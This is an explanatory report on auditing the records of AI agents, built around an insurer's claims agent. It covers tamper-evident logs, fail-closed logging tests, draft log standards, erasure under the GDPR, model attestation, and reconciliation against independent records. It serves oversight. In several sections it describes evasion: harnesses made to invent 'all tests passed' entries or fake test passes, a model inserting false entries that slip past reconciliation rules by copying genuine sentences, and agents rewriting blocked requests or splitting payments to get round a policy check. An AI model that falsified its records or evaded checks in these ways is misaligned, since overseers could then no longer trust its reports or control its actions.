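A public blockchain can serve as that place, since many independent computers maintain it and no single company can quietly change it. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) built a logging system that groups an agent's events into batches, makes a Merkle tree for each batch and links each tree's root to the previous root. The system posts only the resulting 32-byte hash and a link to the previous hash, so no customer data goes onto the blockchain.

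Posting events in batches of 100 would cost an estimated $2.30 per 100,000 events, based on 100 transactions on a test network. At that price, the insurer would pay about $42 a year to post one event per claim, or $420 for ten. In tests, the system detected every edited, deleted, reordered or forked history, with no false alarms. These results are reassuring about the software but expected, because the mathematics guarantees them if the software is correct.

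Most insurers don't need public anchoring, which is a stronger objection to it than cost. Bindschaedler and colleagues themselves conclude that a hash chain on storage that can't be overwritten is enough for internal audits. If the parties already trust an auditor or a timestamping service, sending checkpoints there may be cheaper and simpler. A public ledger is most useful when two organisations haven't agreed on anyone to trust, for example when a repair company's agent and the insurer's agent disagree about who authorised a job.

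The blockchain also stores only a hash of the entries, so they can't be recovered from it if the insurer loses or withholds them. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) proposes a blockchain-anchored record that also covers human approvals and messages between agents. But recording more kinds of events doesn't ensure that every event is recorded, and Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their goals. In Zhao's example, a checkpoint would not have revealed that the fourth email was missing from the log.

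### When the newest entries disappear

An honest insurer can also lose log entries. In an example from Shaw, an agent asks permission to refund $450, receives it and sends the money. A moment later, the database that holds the log crashes and loses the last few seconds of writes. When it restarts, the chain is shorter but still valid, and nothing in it shows that the record of a refund is missing.

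Databases can lose entries this way when, to save time, they confirm a write before it has reached the disk. The designers of some logging software accept this risk deliberately. According to Shaw, the policy engine OPA keeps its decision logs in memory and drops the oldest events if space runs out, and the operators of one gateway for language models reported that their first audit queue had silently lost data in production.

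Shaw tested the opposite design in Oathpost, a program that sits between an agent and its tools. For each tool call, Oathpost checks the company's policy and decides whether to allow the call, refuse it or ask a person. It records the decision in a hash chain and answers only after the database has saved the entry to disk. If it can't record the decision, it returns an error. The agent's software can then either refuse the call, which is the fail-closed setting, or let it run and note that it ran without a decision.

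In each test, Shaw sent Oathpost about 30 requests a second for 75 seconds, and in most tests caused a fault that lasted from the 20th to the 40th second. The 13 kinds of fault included stopping, killing, freezing and slowing the database, cutting the network connection to it, filling its storage, killing Oathpost itself, and disabling the policy engine and a store of temporary counters. Shaw ran five tests for each kind of fault and five without a fault, for a total of 70 tests and 155,946 requests.

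The program that sent the requests kept its own list of the answers, and Shaw compared this list with the chain after each run. Oathpost returned a decision for 125,112 requests, refused 29,166 with an error and left 1,668 unanswered. Every returned decision had exactly one matching record, every record had a corresponding request, and all 70 chains were valid.

To test whether the comparison could detect a loss, Shaw changed a setting so that the database confirmed entries before they reached the disk, then killed the database in five more runs. This time 7 decisions that Oathpost had already returned were missing from the chain, at least one in each run. Oathpost had returned all of them within a tenth of a second of the crash. All five chains still passed every integrity check, so an auditor who had only the chain would have found nothing wrong.

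This control makes the main result much more convincing, but zero losses in 125,112 decisions is weaker evidence than it sounds. Nearly all of the danger falls in the few hundred milliseconds around a fault, so Shaw rejects applying the rule of three to the full count, which would put the upper bound on the loss rate at about 1 in 42,000. For most faults, the useful sample is five runs, and five clean runs would be compatible with losing a record in as many as 45% of such faults. The design itself is a better reason to expect few losses, since Oathpost doesn't write an answer until the record is safe.

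Shaw wrote both Oathpost and the program that checked it, and ran everything on one laptop. The tests didn't include a power cut or a dishonest operator. At times several hundred of the newest entries had no checkpoint yet, and an administrator could have deleted those without breaking the chain. By default, Oathpost lets calls run when no decision arrives, so the guarantee that no call runs without a recorded permission holds only if companies switch to the fail-closed setting.

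### Recorded decisions that never ran

Recording before answering prevents one kind of error but allows another. If Oathpost saves a decision and then crashes, or answers too late, the chain contains a permission that the agent never used. Shaw counted how often this happened, with an answer counting as late after two seconds, the point at which the agent's software stops waiting:

| Fault (five runs, 11,139 requests) | Decisions returned | Recorded but never answered | Answered late |
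|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11,139 | 0 | 0 |
| Database killed | 8,335 | 0 | 221 |
| Database frozen | 8,536 | 31 | 161 |
| Database slowed by 50 ms each way | 8,609 | 149 | 316 |
| Storage full | 9,303 | 0 | 0 |
| Oathpost killed three times | 9,555 | 4 | 833 |
| Counter store killed | 9,494 | 0 | 1,092 |

Across all 70 runs, 287 unanswered requests had a record, and so did one request that Oathpost had refused. Another 4,548 decisions, 3.6% of those returned, arrived late. These rates come from runs where something was broken more than a quarter of the time, so they would be far lower in ordinary use.

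Shaw then did 20 more runs, with 17,810 calls in total, to check whether the calls ran. No call under the fail-closed setting ran without a recorded permission. When Shaw killed the database, the software refused 199 of the 2,183 calls under that setting, though one of the 199 had a decision in the chain. Under the more permissive setting, 65 calls had two records, because the software timed out waiting for a decision, ran the call and recorded that it had none, and Oathpost then recorded one.

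The entry "allow payment of €8,000" in the chain therefore shows the insurer's auditor that the agent had permission to pay, not that it paid. Shaw believes, from reading the code, that if Oathpost saves a decision but returns an error, a retry can create a second record of the same call. An auditor who added up the permissions would then count €16,000 for a single payment. Shaw suggests sending the software's deadline with each request, so that Oathpost doesn't record decisions that would arrive too late. This would reduce unused permissions but couldn't eliminate them, because the connection can always fail after Oathpost saves the record and before it delivers the answer.

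### The cost of recording first

Shaw's laptop could handle a median of 58.5 decisions a second for one customer while returning 99% of answers within half a second. That figure is rough, because the five repetitions ranged from 19.4 to 63.9 a second. At the median rate, the laptop would handle about 5 million decisions a day. The insurer would average far less, 0.6 a second, if each of its 5,000 claims took ten tool calls. Ramp's 843,000 decisions a day average only about 10 a second, although real traffic comes in bursts.

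Saving the record took about 45% of the server's time per decision, but little of that was spent waiting for the disk. When Shaw turned off the wait, the rate rose only from 58.5 to 59.6. The chain was the main constraint because each new entry needs the hash of the one before it, so Oathpost can add only one entry at a time to a customer's chain. Each addition took about 13 milliseconds, mostly to exchange messages with the database and prepare the entry. The disk accounted for only about 2.5 milliseconds. Four customers, each with a separate chain, together got about 3.1 times as many decisions as one.

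Waiting for the disk slows a system more when the system has less other work to do. Shaw cites a prototype by Beshane that saved about 27,000 records a second when it could delay writing to disk, but only 242 when it had to wait for each write. Distance from the database can slow a system even more. Oathpost returned only about one decision a second with a 50-millisecond delay in each direction between it and its database, so a company should keep the two close together.

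Another drawback of fail-closed recording is that work stops when the log does. During most of the database faults, Oathpost refused nearly every request. It usually recovered within about a second of the repair, and never took more than five seconds. Whether to fail closed has to depend on the action. An insurance customer will hardly notice if a payment waits a minute, but an agent that shuts off a leaking gas valve shouldn't have to wait for a database.

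### A common format for agents' logs

Log formats may differ from company to company. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a common one through the IETF. Each entry would record the agent and its version, the action, the outcome, the time and the hash of the previous entry. The format also specifies exactly how software must write each entry, because even an extra space would change the entry's hash.

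Several rules address weaknesses in ordinary logs. Each entry must state whether the software wrote it before, during or after the action. In high-risk systems, an action that moves money or changes outside data needs an entry beforehand recording the authorisation and another afterwards recording the result. This would help the insurer's auditor tell whether an authorised payment was actually made. At higher trust levels, the draft recommends that a component other than the agent write the log.

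Anyone can submit a draft to the IETF, and submission gives it no official standing. Sharif posted the first version in March 2026 and a revision on 19 August. According to Shaw, by November the draft had reached version 11, which added signed statements of completeness, but it was still an individual submission. The August version wrongly gave August 2026 as the start of the EU's logging duties for high-risk systems, which the EU had already postponed. It also wrongly described ISO/IEC 24970, a logging standard, as a standard on the life cycle of AI systems.

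An official IETF format is probably some way off. In *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, Kühlewind (2026) asked in May for a meeting to form a working group on records that link a user's intent, the permissions given and the resulting actions across several companies. The session was part of the IETF's November meeting in San Francisco. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports that identifying AI agents was a recurring theme at the November meeting. The IETF said in its agenda that the session was not a working group meeting and ruled out presentations of proposed solutions.

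The drafts also differ on important choices. Shaw cites one that requires a system to record an approval as used before allowing the action, and another that says software that only observes an agent should generally let actions continue if logging fails. A company that adopts any of these formats now should expect to change it later.

### Deleting personal data without breaking the log

A tamper-evident log works because nobody can remove anything unnoticed. But Article 17 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, lets people in many cases require a company to erase their personal data. If an insurer deletes a customer's diagnosis from the log entry for a €90 travel claim, the entry's hash changes and the chain breaks.

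The insurer can avoid this by keeping the diagnosis in a separate store and putting only its hash in the log. It can then delete the diagnosis later without changing the log entry. But a plain hash isn't enough, because somebody can hash every likely value and see which one matches. A century has only about 36,500 possible birth dates, and a computer can hash them all in well under a second. The same attack works on a diagnosis from a standard list.

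A salt prevents such guessing. It is a long random number that the software hashes together with the data:

hash in the log = H(salt, followed by the data)

The insurer stores the salt with the diagnosis, outside the log. As long as both exist, an auditor can hash them again and confirm that the diagnosis hasn't changed since the agent made its decision. When the insurer deletes both, the hash stays in the log and the chain remains valid. Anyone testing a guess at the diagnosis would also have to guess the salt, and a 128-bit salt has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values. Each item needs its own salt so the insurer can erase one without affecting the others. The insurer also has to delete the salt and the data from its backups.

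Sharif's August draft doesn't go this far. It keeps raw inputs and outputs out of the log but replaces them with plain hashes, and it recommends keeping any hash of the full content even after an erasure. The draft states that nobody can recover the data from this hash. That claim is reasonable for a long letter, but not for a standard form on which an attacker knows every field except the diagnosis.

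If a whole entry must be deleted, the draft calls for replacing it with a "tombstone", a stub that keeps the original entry's hash so that the next entry can still link to it. The chain still verifies, but the hash doesn't cover the stub's stated reason for the deletion, so an insurer could replace the embarrassing refusal with a tombstone and falsely claim that the customer had asked for erasure. An auditor who finds tombstones should therefore ask to see the erasure requests.

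Encryption can limit what auditors see. In the system that Bindschaedler and colleagues built, each event has its own key, so an auditor investigating three events out of a thousand receives only three keys. But the software derives all the keys from one master secret and can recreate any of them, so the insurer can't erase an event just by deleting its key and would have to delete the encrypted data as well.

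### Which model made the decision?

A valid log also doesn't prove which model produced a decision. In Sharif's format, the model's name is an optional text field, and whoever writes the entry can put any name in it. Suppose the insurer's vendor promises its best model but uses a cheaper one on busy days. If the vendor's software still reports the better model's name, the log won't show the switch.

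Hardware attestation can provide evidence from the machine that ran the model. Some processors can run software in a protected area that the machine's administrator is not supposed to be able to read or change. The processor hashes the software it has loaded and signs the hash with a key from the manufacturer. If the hash covers the model's files, the insurer can compare it with the hash of the version it tested. The insurer can do this without seeing the files, so the vendor can keep the model secret. This would be a good way to detect an unannounced change of model between audits.

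In August, Poireault reported on TRACE, an open standard for such evidence about AI agents, in *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* (2026). TRACE is meant to help prove that agents and open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, handle sensitive data according to policy (Decipher, *Linux Foundation Backs New TRACE AI Security Standard*, 2026). A shared standard should make the evidence easier to compare, but the insurer would still have to trust the manufacturer and the physical security of the machine. That trust is harder to justify when the vendor under audit owns the machine. In 2025, researchers demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack that could let someone with physical access to a server extract the keys used to make these signatures.

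Cryptographic proofs of inference don't depend on trusting the hardware. A language model calculates its output from the input and fixed values called weights. The vendor publishes a commitment to the weights, which works much like a hash, and then produces a short proof that a particular output follows from a particular input and those weights. The insurer can check the proof without seeing the weights.

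Producing the proof takes far more computing than running the model. The 2024 paper on one method, zkLLM, reports that proving one run of a model with 13 billion weights took up to 15 minutes. At that speed, one proof for each of the insurer's 5,000 daily claims would occupy about 52 machines around the clock. A claim usually needs several runs, and leading models are much larger. Faster methods would need less computing, but in 2026 it probably makes more sense to request proofs for only a few important decisions, such as the five large home claims that the agent refuses each day.

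Neither attestation nor a proof shows that the model decided correctly. The right model can still refuse a claim because it read the wrong investigator's report. The vendor could also run the right model ten times on the same claim, get valid evidence for each answer and log only the cheapest answer. To rule that out, the insurer and the vendor would have to fix the model's random numbers before it runs, for example by deriving them from the hash of the claim's first log entry. The evidence would also have to cover those numbers.

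## How can an auditor tell whether a record is complete and true?

A valid hash chain shows that nobody has changed an entry since the harness wrote it. If the harness wrote "policy lapsed in March" about a family that had paid on time, the chain would still be valid. An auditor can find the mistake only by comparing the entry with something the harness did not write.

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang et al., 2026) measured how much such a comparison adds. The study covered coding agents, but the insurer has the same problem because its harness also writes the record of its agent's work.

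### Sixteen frameworks with one writer

Dai and colleagues examined the source code of sixteen agent frameworks to see whether any kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. None did. Three kept a log whose entries are never changed or removed, but the agent's own software wrote it. The other thirteen had no such log.

A language model did the reading and had to quote a file and line for every verdict. A model from another company also found no framework that qualified. No person checked this finding. The sample left out products without public source code, such as Claude Code, so some commercial systems may do better.

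The researchers then made a harness write false records. They added a hash chain to the record kept by aider, a coding tool, and ran it 28 times. In 14 runs, aider left one of the model's replies out of the record. In the other 14, it added a paragraph the model had never written, which claimed that every test had passed. As expected, the hash chain verified on all 28 records, because it covers whatever the harness writes. Logs sold as "tamper-proof" can therefore still be inaccurate.

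### Tool calls that SWE-agent left out

Records can also be incomplete when no one has tampered with them. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts only one tool call per reply. If the model sends three at once, the harness rejects the reply, prompts the model for a single call, and saves neither the reply nor the rejection.

Dai and colleagues ran the released version of SWE-agent with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which sent 412 tool calls in 28 runs. The saved records omitted 37 of those calls (9%), and 19 of the 28 records were missing at least one. Of the missing calls, 21 had arrived together with other calls and 14 contained an argument that SWE-agent rejects. The researchers could not explain the other two. Every entry in the records was accurate, but nothing in them showed that calls were missing.

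Most harnesses did better. Among 365 unaltered records from five harnesses, 33 would have misled a reader, and 31 of those came from SWE-agent.

The refused calls never ran, so the record was mostly missing attempts rather than actions, but attempts can still matter to an auditor. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that tries to send an email, is blocked by a policy check, rewrites the email and gets a person's approval on the second try. If the record contains only the approved email, the auditor can't tell whether the agent corrected a mistake or found a way around the policy. The insurer would have the same problem if its record omitted a refused request for €30,000 and showed only the agent's later request for €9,900 on the same claim.

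### How well readers notice an altered record

To test whether an experienced reader could notice a false or incomplete record, Dai and colleagues copied 115 records and made one change in each copy. They removed an entry, changed one (from a failed test to a passed one, for example) or added one for an event that never happened. They refined the changes until a strong model that saw both versions side by side could not reliably pick out the altered one. Three AI models and twenty people then judged single records.

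| Reader | Altered records called altered | Unaltered records called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| People (majority of three) | 37% | 10% |

Gemini's 85% detection rate overstates its accuracy, because it also labeled two in five unaltered records as altered. Claude Sonnet 5 performed best overall but missed half of the alterations.

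With the record, the same models correctly named the fault that the agent had been working on in 74% to 91% of runs, compared with at most 17% when they had only the finished code. But each model overstated how many of its quotations had support beyond the agent's own words. The share it labelled as supported was 18 to 55 percentage points higher than the share a mechanical check found. So when an AI auditor reports that several sources confirm a refusal, the agent may only have given the same reason in several places.

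The wording of the question made a large difference in detecting invented entries. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 5 what had happened in the 14 aider runs with the invented paragraph, it repeated the paragraph as the agent's report every time. When they asked whether the record was a faithful account, it flagged all 14. The direct question did not help with missing entries. DeepSeek V4 Pro judged 8 of the 14 records with a missing reply to be unfaithful, but it also judged 11 of the 14 honest records to be unfaithful.

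### Comparing two records in both directions

A second writer is a party outside the agent and its harness that keeps its own record of the same actions. Dai and colleagues kept two such records, at points a harness can't avoid. One log copied every message between the harness and the model, and the other recorded every program that started and every file that changed.

Software then compared this outside log with the harness's record, a process called reconciliation. The harness left out any entry that appears only in the outside log, and invented or changed any entry that appears only in its own record.

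The main test used 84 new runs of three harnesses, and the researchers fixed the rules for the comparison before the first run. The comparison detected 64 of 66 alterations: all 19 invented entries, 16 of 17 changed entries and 29 of 30 missing entries. It raised no false alarms in the 84 unaltered records. It reported missing entries in 15 of them, but SWE-agent had in fact dropped those calls. With two more harnesses included, the comparison detected 116 of 122 alterations and raised no false alarms in 140 records.

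These results are far better than any reader achieved, but the insurer could still get false alarms. By the rule of three, finding none in 140 records is compatible with a true rate as high as about 2%, or roughly 100 claims a day. The rules also take work to get right. In an earlier test, the comparison flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records, mostly because harnesses don't send the last output of a run back to the model, so the outside log had no copy. After the researchers exempted such harmless differences, it flagged one. Any company that starts reconciling records can expect a similar period in which most mismatches are harmless.

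The researchers also gave a model the complete rules and asked it to add a false entry to each of 100 records without triggering an alarm. The 65 attempts that used newly written text failed, but the 35 that copied a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the record all succeeded, because the rules checked only whether the sentence had occurred, not how often. Changing one line so that each genuine sentence counted only once would have stopped those 35, and this change caught all 50 attempts in the second round. The stricter rule also flagged 2 of 21 unaltered records from one harness, where the original rules had flagged none.

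The tests involved five harnesses and fourteen programming tasks, each lasting at most seven minutes. An insurance claim can stay open for months and pass through several systems, so reconciling it will be harder. But the insurer doesn't need to compare every sentence. It can begin with a few important actions, such as payments, which already have an excellent second writer.

### A claim about large payments

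Suppose the insurer states that a person approved every payment over €10,000 that its agent made in March. As Zhao recommends, the insurer defines the terms of this claim before anyone opens a record. Version 2 of its payment policy requires each such payment to fall within a grant that a person approved beforehand. A grant is a permission that a separate authorization server issues and logs, and here it must state the amount and the payee.

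Three records will decide the matter, each with a different writer. The harness writes the agent's log, the authorization server writes the list of grants, and the bank writes the list of payments. Zhao's rule then allows three verdicts:

- The claim is contradicted if the records establish that at least one payment in its scope broke the policy.
- It is supported if there is evidence that the records include every payment in its scope, and each one met the policy.
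- Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor names the record that is missing.

Here are three of the payments the auditor finds:

| Payment | Agent's log | Authorization server | Bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| €14,200 to a roofer | Paid, cites grant 118 | Grant 118: a named employee approved €14,200 to this roofer two minutes earlier | €14,200 to this roofer |
| €22,500 to a customer | Paid, with a click on "Approve" in the agent's own interface | No grant | €22,500 to this customer |
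| €31,000 to a builder | No entry | No grant | €31,000 to this builder |

The roofer's payment met the policy, and the auditor can rely on that finding because three parties recorded the same thing separately.

The customer's payment contradicts the claim, because the bank's list proves that the money left, the agent's log shows that the agent sent it, and nobody issued a grant. This verdict depends on the list of grants being complete. If the server had lost that hour's entries when somebody moved its storage, a grant might have existed, and the auditor would have to call the payment undecidable. Zhao treats such a loss as a record-keeping failure, which the auditor reports separately.

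Like the fourth email in Zhao's example, the builder's payment can't be decided yet. The insurer's claim covers only the agent's payments, so the auditor first has to find out who sent this one, perhaps from the bank's record of which login released it. If the claim had covered every large payment from the account, whoever sent it, the missing grant alone would contradict the claim.

The auditor should also look for payments that appear in the agent's log but not on the bank's list. Some of these will be harmless, since Shaw's tests showed that software can record a permission that nobody uses. But if the log lists a claim as paid and the bank has no record of paying it, a customer may still be waiting for the money.

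Matching the three records is easy if every payment carries the claim number and a unique reference. Without them, two payments of €12,000 to the same roofer look identical, and one grant could seem to cover both. The auditor also has to allow for timing, because a payment the agent released late on 31 March may appear on the bank's list for April.

### Two histories with the same log

Zhao compares two possible histories to prove that even a perfect March log could not support the claim if the auditor had only the agent's log.

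In the first history, the agent made two large payments, both with valid grants, and logged them. In the second, it made the same two payments and a third without a grant, which it left out of the log. The claim is true in the first history and false in the second, but the log is identical, so any rule that uses only the log must give the same verdict in both. "Supported" would be wrong in the second history and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, so a rule that is never wrong must answer "undecidable". The argument resembles the one about the two hospitals with the same audit record, but here the missing fact is a whole action.

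An auditor can tell the two histories apart by checking the bank's list, which contains two payments in the first and three in the second. Signatures, hash chains and checkpoints don't help, because the third payment never entered the log.

The proof also shows why contradicting a claim is much easier than supporting it. Once the auditor has established that the agent sent €22,500 without a grant, the claim that every payment had a grant stays false, even if the auditor later finds a thousand other payments that did. To support the claim, the auditor has to rule out every possible unapproved payment, including any that left no trace in the records at hand.

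Suppose the agent pays 45 large home claims a day, each for more than €10,000. The claim about March then covers 1,395 payments, all of which have to match. Even if a random sample of 60 showed no exceptions, about 70 of the payments could still be unapproved. Software can compare all 1,395 in seconds, so the insurer has no reason to sample.

Zhao's proof uses an idealised model in which the second writer accurately records everything that passes through it and the audited party can't alter that record. The model also assumes that the audited party may leave actions out of its own log but never invents any. Real harnesses can both omit and invent actions, as the aider experiment showed. The proof also gives only necessary conditions, so an auditor who has a second record may still lack enough evidence for the claim. Zhao has not tested the method on a real deployment.

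The claim that a person approved every payment would also be false if even one of the 1,395 was unapproved. The insurer could instead claim that a person approved at least 99.9% of them, which allows one exception. It would still need the bank's list to know the total and calculate the percentage.

### Why a click is weaker than a grant

The recorded click on "Approve" for the €22,500 payment may not prove that someone gave the approval the policy requires, because the agent's own software recorded it. If a bug made the interface log a click whenever a window closed, the record would look the same.

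The log entry may also fail to show what the person approved. The interface might have displayed "Settle claim 4471?" without an amount, or the agent might have changed the payee's account number after the person clicked. In either case, even a click made in good faith is weak evidence that the person approved the payment that went out.

With a grant, the employee signs in to the authorization server and sees the amount and the payee. The server records the approval and issues a signed permission for that payment only. The payment program checks the permission before releasing money and refuses if the agent asks for €25,500 or a different account.

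Zhao quotes a draft standard on agent authorization that makes the same distinction. It says that confirmations in an agent's interface "do not by themselves constitute authorization" and that a grant has to back them. The draft replaced *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, which an IETF working group had adopted.

Payment law has a close precedent. *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*, a chapter of an EU regulation, requires payment providers to show the payer the amount and the payee, and to generate a code specific to both. The provider may accept only a code that corresponds to the original amount. This is why a banking app shows the shop and the price before asking for a fingerprint. The rule is for electronic payments and may not cover approvals inside an insurer, but the insurer can copy the design.

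An approver can confirm several payments at once. According to *Dynamic linking for batch transactions*, a question put to the European Banking Authority, the code for a batch must be specific to its total amount and the specified payees. The insurer could issue one grant for a day's windscreen payments on the same terms.

A standard software format for such grants also exists. *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell) defines how a permission can carry the details of an action. An earlier draft (IETF, 2022) gives the example of transferring 45 euros to one named merchant. Companies seem to have rarely combined these pieces. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 89 sources and found few documented deployments in which people can reliably trace each important action to a person, confirm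 that it stayed within what that person delegated, and contest it afterwards.

An approval still doesn't show that the approver understood the payment. An employee who has approved 139 other payments that day may read the amount and the payee without taking in either.

### The delay from checking first

Checking each action before it runs takes some time. Nian and colleagues tested their own program, Aegis, which intercepts an agent's tool calls, compares them with a policy and keeps signed, hash-chained records. They report that over 1,000 consecutive calls it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, and no more than 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls. At the median, a claim that needs ten tool calls would take less than a tenth of a second longer, which no customer would notice.

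These figures probably understate how long it takes to write a record that must survive a crash, because the steps Nian and colleagues list in the 8.3 milliseconds do not include waiting for the record to reach the disk.

False alarms would burden the insurer more than the delay would. Aegis stopped all 48 attacks in a prepared set, but it also wrongly stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. If the agent made ten harmless calls for each of 5,000 claims a day, the same rate would interrupt 600 of them. The insurer could avoid most of these interruptions by requiring grants only for consequential actions, such as payments, and letting the agent look up policies without one.

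A program that applies fixed rules can check whether a payment over €10,000 has a grant, but not whether the agent read the fire report correctly.

### How a second writer can fail

A second writer is useful only if it is independent. If the same manager runs the claims agent and the authorization server, someone under pressure could add a grant after the payment and backdate it. The insurer's finance department could also remove a line from the payment list if the list passes through it before reaching the auditor. The auditor can avoid that by getting the list directly from the bank, as financial auditors already do with balances.

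Dai and colleagues also had this problem, because whoever ran their test environment could have rewritten the outside log. So they asked the model's provider for its stored copies of all 708 model calls in the main test, and every copy matched. For the two harnesses they added later, the provider returned copies of only about three quarters of the calls. An insurer that wants to rely on such copies should arrange for the provider to keep them.

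Few second writers of a record are completely independent of the agent, so an audit report should explain how independent they are. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends against using the word "verified" alone. A report should state who did the checking, what evidence they used, how separate they were from the agent, and any assumptions they share with it.

An agent can also bypass a second writer. The bank's list covers one account, so it would not include a payment from another account or €12,000 in vouchers from a repair chain. Dai and colleagues blocked such routes by running each harness in a restricted network whose only exit was the logging program, and no run made an outside connection. The insurer could similarly restrict the agent's login to one payment program. It should also check for payments split to stay below €10,000.

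Finally, outside logs lose entries too. If no log is complete, an auditor can sometimes estimate how many actions all of them missed. The method, capture-recapture, comes from counting hidden populations. Say the agent sends messages to customers, its own log lists 900 of them, a messaging supplier's log lists 800, and 720 appear in both. The supplier's log contains 80% of the messages in the agent's log. If it also contains 80% of all messages, the total is

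900 × 800 / 720 = 1,000

The two logs contain 980 different messages between them, so about 20 are in neither.

This estimate works only if the logs lose entries independently. If one network failure wiped another 200 messages from both logs, the three counts would not change and the estimate would still be 1,000.

Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested a version of the method by replaying recorded agent sessions while repeatedly killing the programs that forwarded the logs. The estimate's 95% interval contained the true number of actions in 269 of 277 runs, or 97%. If the 23 runs that Theodoro set aside count as failures, the figure is 90%. The estimate relied heavily on a record of the system's final state, such as which orders had changed. With only the two logs, the interval contained the true number in 10 of the 277 runs.

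The method can fail without warning. In one simulation, the logs lost entries a fifth more often for actions that left no mark on the final state. The interval then contained the true number only 19% of the time, but it was barely wider than before. The insurer could also learn from an estimate that 20 messages are missing, but not which customers received them. An estimate is a reasonable fallback for messages, but for payments the bank's list is much better.

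### Decisions that leave no outside trace

Reconciling payments with the bank's records can't reveal a claim that the insurer wrongly left unpaid. When the agent refused the claim for the burned house, no money moved and nobody needed a grant, so neither outside record has an entry. All 1,395 payments in March could match the bank's records even though the family is still waiting for €300,000.

For these cases the insurer needs a second record, made when claims arrive by a system other than the agent. The web portal that receives claims could number each one and send the customer a receipt before the agent sees it. Every evening, a program could compare the portal's list with the bank's list of payments and the mail system's record of refusal letters. Any claim with neither a payment nor a refusal letter after 30 days would go to a person. This would find claims that the agent closed silently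 or never opened.

It would also give the insurer a full list of refusals to sample from, which the agent can't shorten. But it wouldn't show which refusals were wrong. The customer may know, and the receipt proves that they made a claim, but most people don't appeal. Underpayments are similar. The bank can confirm that a customer received €1,460 but doesn't know that the policy entitled them to €1,500.

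The hardest case to audit is a claim that was never filed. Suppose a customer phones about a burst pipe, and the agent wrongly tells them that their policy doesn't cover it. The customer hangs up without filing a claim, so there is no claim number, letter or payment. The phone company's records show only that somebody called for four minutes. An auditor can check the agent's account of what was said only if the insurer has a recording from a system that the agent doesn't control.

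### True records of wrong decisions

Even complete and accurate records can describe a bad decision. Suppose the family with the burned house paid its premium, but the insurer's premium system filed the payment under another customer's policy. The agent looked up the family's policy, saw "lapsed in March" and refused the claim. The harness logged each step correctly, the model provider's copy matches, and the mail system has the letter. An auditor who compared these three records would find no discrepancy, because the error was already in the premium system before any of them began.

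In a comparable case, Dai and colleagues altered a harness so that when a test failed, it reported a pass to the model and in its own record. The log of messages to the model then contained the same falsehood as the harness's record. The other outside log had noted the code that the test program itself returned when it finished, which exposed all 11 false passes and raised no alarm on 14 honest runs.

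The insurer likewise needs evidence from closer to the event. The bank's list of incoming payments would show that the family paid its premium, and the fire brigade's own report would show that the investigator's report in the file described a different house. An auditor can't collect such evidence for 5,000 claims a day, but could for the five large home claims that the agent refuses.

Even a complete and true record can't settle some questions, such as whether a fire was an accident or whether the wear on a pipe was gradual enough to exclude a claim. Two honest experts may disagree about these. Zhao leaves out policies that depend on the meaning of a text, such as a rule against disclosing anything that could identify a customer, because the fields in a log can't show whether an agent followed them. Every record of a payment can also be true when the amount is wrong, for example if a person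 properly approved €14,200 for a roof that should have cost €9,000.

Good records are most useful once somebody has found the error. If the agent's log includes which system supplied each fact and when, the insurer can search for every other refusal that relied on a misfiled premium, including those affecting customers who never complained.

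## How can auditing run alongside an agent every day?

Continuous auditing tests records soon after a system writes them, often on the same day. A record that exposes a wrongful refusal is little help to the family with the burned house if nobody checks it until the following January. Continuous auditing is nearly forty years old, much older than language models.

### Audit tools inside the company's software

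In *Continuous Auditing of Database Applications* (1989, reprinted 2018), accounting researchers Groomer and Murthy proposed building the auditor's tools into a company's own programs. They described embedded audit modules, which are sections of code that capture whatever matters to an auditor while the application runs. They also showed how to add the modules to a database and gave auditors a way to look up the captured information.

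Around the same time, AT&T Bell Laboratories developed a system for the telephone company's internal auditors, which Vasarhelyi and Halper presented in *The Continuous Audit of Online Systems* (1991, reprinted 2018). Vasarhelyi later explained how it worked in *CPAS/CCM experiences* (1996). Extra code can slow a large billing system, so the designers left the audited systems almost untouched. They sent copies of the ordinary management reports to a separate workstation, where a program extracted the figures and compared them with what the auditors expected. Auditors could then run tests every day that they would normally run once a year.

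Some tests checked that totals agreed. For example, the dollars billed should equal the invoices received, minus those that failed a check, plus or minus any change in the invoices held back. Other tests compared totals with what typical ratios would predict. In Vasarhelyi's invented example, records of long-distance calls arrive on magnetic tape, and the usual number of calls per tape, price and discount imply about $35,000 of bills per tape. If 100 tapes produce only $3 million of bills, someone should investigate the shortfall of about $500,000.

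A ratio test would suit the insurer. Suppose its agent normally refuses about 500 of the 5,000 claims a day, and chance alone would rarely change that number by more than about 40. When the new model version wrongly refuses 300 burst-pipe claims, the count rises to 800, which would set off an alarm on the first day without anyone reading a file. But the test would miss a fault that added 10 refusals a day, and it could not detect one severe error every two days.

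### Why adoption was slow

Survey estimates of how many companies adopted continuous auditing differ. In 2006, half of the firms that answered a PricewaterhouseCoopers survey used some continuous auditing techniques, according to *Putting Continuous Auditing Theory into Practice* (2018). *From CAATTs Adoption to Continuous Auditing Systems Implementation* (2012) cites a 2009 study that found continuous auditing at about a quarter of organisations that already used computer-assisted audit tools. Part of the difference may be that "some techniques" could mean a single monthly test for duplicate invoices.

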